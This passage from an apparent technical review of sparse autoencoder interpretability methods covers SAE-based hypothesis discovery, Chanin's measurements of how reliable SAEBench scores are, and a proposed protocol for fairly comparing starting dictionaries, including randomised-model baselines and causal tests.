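Marks prefers tests in which a person reads the latents and removes those a classifier shouldn't use, such as gender latents in a classifier of professions. This can work without labelled examples of gender, which an ordinary probe would need. But Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also does well on that task.

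### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that in all these failures the researcher names the concept in advance, and that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one application, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, selected latents that predicted how much engagement a headline received, and turned the descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and raters found them more helpful. In another, a latent for "rabbit" was active before a model began the line of a poem that ended in that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

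Low sensitivity does less damage when latents are used to generate hypotheses. Once a latent has led researchers to suspect that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can label the headlines for protest directly and no longer need the latent. This check catches false hypotheses, but it doesn't reveal concepts that have no latent in the dictionary. The evidence on headlines also comes from the same five people who wrote the position paper. In the study of posts about ChatGPT, k-means found most of the topics that an SAE found.

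The two sides partly agree. The DeepMind researcher who defended the probing test also considered discovery the most promising use of SAEs, but was unsure whether it should be the field's main focus.

### How large a difference has to be

Comparing two starting dictionaries probably means looking for small differences, which the standard tests can miss. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench tests five times on one released SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

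| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds don't include differences between training runs. To measure those, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and probing with one latent and with five latents on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The automated interpretability score wasn't one of the seven. Chanin also couldn't check that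 score against known features, because it requires real text and synthetic activations don't come with any.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation had a worse problem, because scores on both fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents, as if untrained SAEs were better. Chanin recommends using neither. This weakens the evidence on disentanglement for whitening, end-to-end fine-tuning and aligned training, which were each evaluated with at least one of the two. A measure that falls during training could also make a starting dictionary look better merely because an SAE that started from it learned less.

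### Testing a starting dictionary fairly

The automated score may be biased in favour of datapoint initialisation. If training leaves an atom near the activation it was copied from, the latent may fire only on texts very similar to the original, such as recipes for a particular kind of cake. Such a latent would score well because it is easy to describe, but it would miss most other texts that fit a description like "baking". A fair comparison therefore also has to measure sensitivity, which is how often a latent fires on texts that fit its description.

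Both kinds of SAE should have the same number of latents and the same k, since sensitivity depends on both. The comparison should also match latents by how often they fire. If one set of starting weights keeps more rare latents alive, Tian and colleagues' filter would remove more latents from that SAE, and the averages would cover different kinds of latent.

A randomised network can reveal how much of any gain depends on what the language model has learned. Let S be the average interpretability score. The researcher trains SAEs from both starts on the trained model and on a randomised copy, and calculates

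$$(S_{\text{data}}-S_{\text{random}})_{\text{trained}}-(S_{\text{data}}-S_{\text{random}})_{\text{randomised}}$$

For example, if the data start scores 0.86 on the trained model and 0.81 on the randomised one, and the other start scores 0.80 and 0.77, the data start gains 0.06 on the trained model and 0.04 on the randomised one. Only 0.02 of the gain then depends on what the model learned. Combining four scores adds noise. If each score is as noisy as in Chanin's test, the smallest reliable difference grows from 0.016 to about 0.023, so a difference of 0.02 would not be reliable without repeated evaluations. Several training seeds for each start are also necessary.

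The last requirement is a causal test, which is needed because neither the score nor sensitivity depends on the latent's atom. Deleting a latent, or adding a multiple of its atom, should change the model's output in the way the latent's description predicts, and should do so more than an equally large change in a random direction. This test makes sense only on the trained model, because a randomised model's predictions are useless with or without the change.
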